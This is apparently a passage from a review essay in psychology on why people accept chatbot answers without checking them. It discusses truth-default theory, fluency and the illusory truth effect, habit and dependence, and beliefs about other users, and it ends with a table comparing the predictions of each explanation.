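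If people rely on a chatbot they doubt because they don't think to check its answers, a reminder should lead them to check more, even if it contains no information. Putting "Is this right?" next to every answer, for example, should have no effect on people who already weigh the error rate, the stakes and the effort of checking, because it gives no information about any of them.

Kim, Liao and colleagues came close to testing this with randomly assigned hedges. Participants reported more web searches after seeing the hedges, but they couldn't know that the hedges were random and may have treated them as informative. Blanchard and colleagues also include a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that interface features designed to make people think about an AI system's suggestion can reduce overreliance. The evidence from the verification button in Liao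 and Sundar's experiment is ambiguous because the button both reminded people to check and made checking easy.

Levine reports that people made suspicious catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest statements, so their overall accuracy changes little. In signal detection terms, suspicion shifts their bias and leaves their sensitivity about the same. People do much better when they can check facts, use what they already know, or consider motives. Smooth liars fool nearly everyone who judges by manner, and a chatbot's tone is an equally poor guide to its accuracy.

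A claim may influence people even after they reject it. According to Pantazi and colleagues (2018), people let statements marked as false affect their judgments, and misremember them as true, even when nothing distracts them.

Truth-default theory is about honesty, but a chatbot can be wrong without anyone lying. People may also be less trusting online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis covering more than 190,000 people, who more often rejected true information than accepted false information. Experiments of this kind usually ask people to judge each item, which would trigger doubt. But participants in lie-detection experiments are also asked to judge, and they still lean toward belief, so the source seems to matter. A chatbot's answer to a person's question may be more like a reply in conversation than a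 headline in a news feed.

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) raises the possibility that fluent AI text is weakening people's tendency to believe text by default. If so, people should become warier of everything they read, and that tendency would explain less and less of their reliance on chatbots.

A missing trigger can't explain everyone's behavior. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study had to think about how hard each question was for the chatbot, which is a fairly strong trigger, but 63 of the 199 never visited an ordinary website.

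### Fluent and repeated claims

Psychologists call a statement fluent if it is easy to process, and people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. In the illusory truth effect, people judge statements they have seen before to be truer than new ones because repetition makes a statement more fluent.

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition makes statements seem truer whether or not people know the relevant facts. Participants read a set of statements, then judged the truth of a longer list that mixed those statements with new ones. Half of the items concerned facts that people knew and half concerned facts that they didn't. Researchers had long assumed that knowledge prevents the effect, so that someone who knows the Pacific is the largest ocean would not be convinced by reading twice that it is the Atlantic.

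Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people reach such a judgment. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that fluency leads them to answer "true", and G the chance that they answer "true" when guessing. If people consult their knowledge first, the chance that they call a false statement true is

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F)G]

If fluency can override knowledge, the chance is

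F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.4. Repetition then raises acceptance of the false statement from 12% to 14% in the knowledge-first model, and from 28% to 46% in the fluency-first model. The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better.

A later paper, *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), disputes this conclusion. In its reanalysis of seven earlier data sets with revised models, no model clearly fit best. In a new experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition increased belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fit these answers well, but the fluency-first model did not.

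In the second experiment, 126 students got a hint before each statement. Helpful hints made them much better at telling true statements from false ones but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. Neither model fitted these answers well, though the knowledge-first model came closer. Knowledge therefore seems to weaken the illusory truth effect when a falsehood is obvious, without reliably removing it.

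Chatbot users mostly ask about things they don't know, where they are least protected against believing falsehoods. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) studied people who considered each statement's accuracy when they first read it. According to a British Psychological Society summary, this helped only when people already had the relevant knowledge, such as that Mercury, not Venus, is the planet closest to the sun. It did not later protect them from obscure falsehoods, such as that the twenty-first US president was Garfield.

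The illusory truth effect is also smaller among people who expect falsehoods when they first see the statements, according to *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020). Experimenters often warn participants that some statements will be false, so standard experiments may understate the effect in daily life. In *"Questioning" the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) had people process largely unfamiliar claims as questions, which reduced the effect of repetition but did not eliminate it. A user who questions a chatbot's answer while reading it might be partly protected in the same way.

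The fluency explanation predicts that people will believe the same claim more when it is easier to read or when they have seen it before, even if they know better. This should happen even when the error rate, the stakes and the effort of checking stay the same. Longer explanations and a more conversational style have made people more willing to believe chatbots. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 14 of 16 participants assumed a software-help assistant was right because its response was well formatted. Another participant kept trusting ChatGPT after it invented a menu option called Zigzag.

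These results don't isolate fluency, because a long explanation or a neat list of steps can also look like a sign of competence. Repetition would be easier to test. Researchers could have a chatbot make the same false claim in one answer or in several, then compare how many people who already knew the truth came to accept the claim. Users who repeat a question to be sure may be exposing themselves to this effect.

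### Habit and dependence

People who have used a chatbot daily for years may treat its answers differently than beginners do. In *From algorithm aversion to AI dependence* (2026), Kim, Usman, Garvey and Duhachek propose that users can move from an initial aversion to algorithms, through well-calibrated use, to dependence. They call the last stage cognitive surrender, when users no longer monitor the thinking they have handed to the AI. Shaw and Nave use the same term for something that can happen on a single puzzle.

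Much of this account is theory. Blanchard and colleagues, including Garvey, describe their review as a framework drawing on existing literature. They treat people's tendency to accept unverified output from organizations' chatbots as an open question. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, also make a conceptual argument. They suggest that features such as personalized responses and emotional validation foster dependence, and they call for research on the shift from support to dependence.

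The habit account predicts that people check a chatbot's answers less as they use it more, but sensible learning would have the same effect. Suppose a user starts out treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then sees 48 answers that all prove right. The estimated chance that the next answer is wrong falls from 50% to 2%, so checking less is justified. A user who depends on the chatbot out of habit would keep skipping checks even after noticing a run of errors or moving from recipes to visa forms, while a user who had learned sensibly would start checking again.

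Testing whether habit explains this reliance would take months, and the relevant experiments lasted a single session. In Yu and colleagues' third study, early use of AI led to more use. That could be the start of a habit, but using AI doesn't mean accepting its answers unchecked. Bo and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users didn't rely on the advice more than others did, which counts slightly against the habit explanation. Steven Feldman's new false citation after the judge's warning looks like a habit that continued after conditions changed, but it is only one case.

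### Comparing the explanations

The self–other explanation needs testing as much as its rivals do. Unlike them, it predicts that people's opinion of *other* users affects how much they check, even if their opinion of their own ability stays the same. Experimenters could tell some participants that other users catch more errors than the participants had assumed. If overplacement matters only because people overestimate how many errors they would notice, this information should not change how much they check. If checking did increase, the researchers would still have to rule out that participants were copying other users.

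Evidence about self-confidence alone is mixed. People who learned that they were worse at spotting false news than they had thought wanted more protection from it, as the explanation requires. But Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, in which people who were more confident in their own ability at a task reported more critical thinking, while those who were more confident in the AI reported less.

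| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance is reasonable | Doubling the loss from an error increases checking as much as halving the cost of a check | Mixed. Links reduced overreliance, but some lawyers skipped easy checks with high stakes |
| General attitudes predict specific acts poorly | Doubt about one answer predicts what people do with it better than distrust of chatbots does | Fairly good for rejecting answers, weaker for looking them up |
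| People accept statements by default | A reminder that contains no information increases checking | Good for conversations between people, indirect for chatbots |
| Fluent or repeated claims feel true | Easier wording or repetition increases belief in the same claim, even among people who know better | Strong for repeated statements, suggestive for chatbots |
| Use turns into dependence | Long-term users keep skipping checks after errors become more common or the stakes rise | Mostly theory, plus experiments lasting one session |
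| People think others are easier to mislead | Changing people's opinion of other users changes how much they check, even if their opinion of themselves stays the same | No direct test. People who felt superior at spotting misinformation reported more fact-checking |
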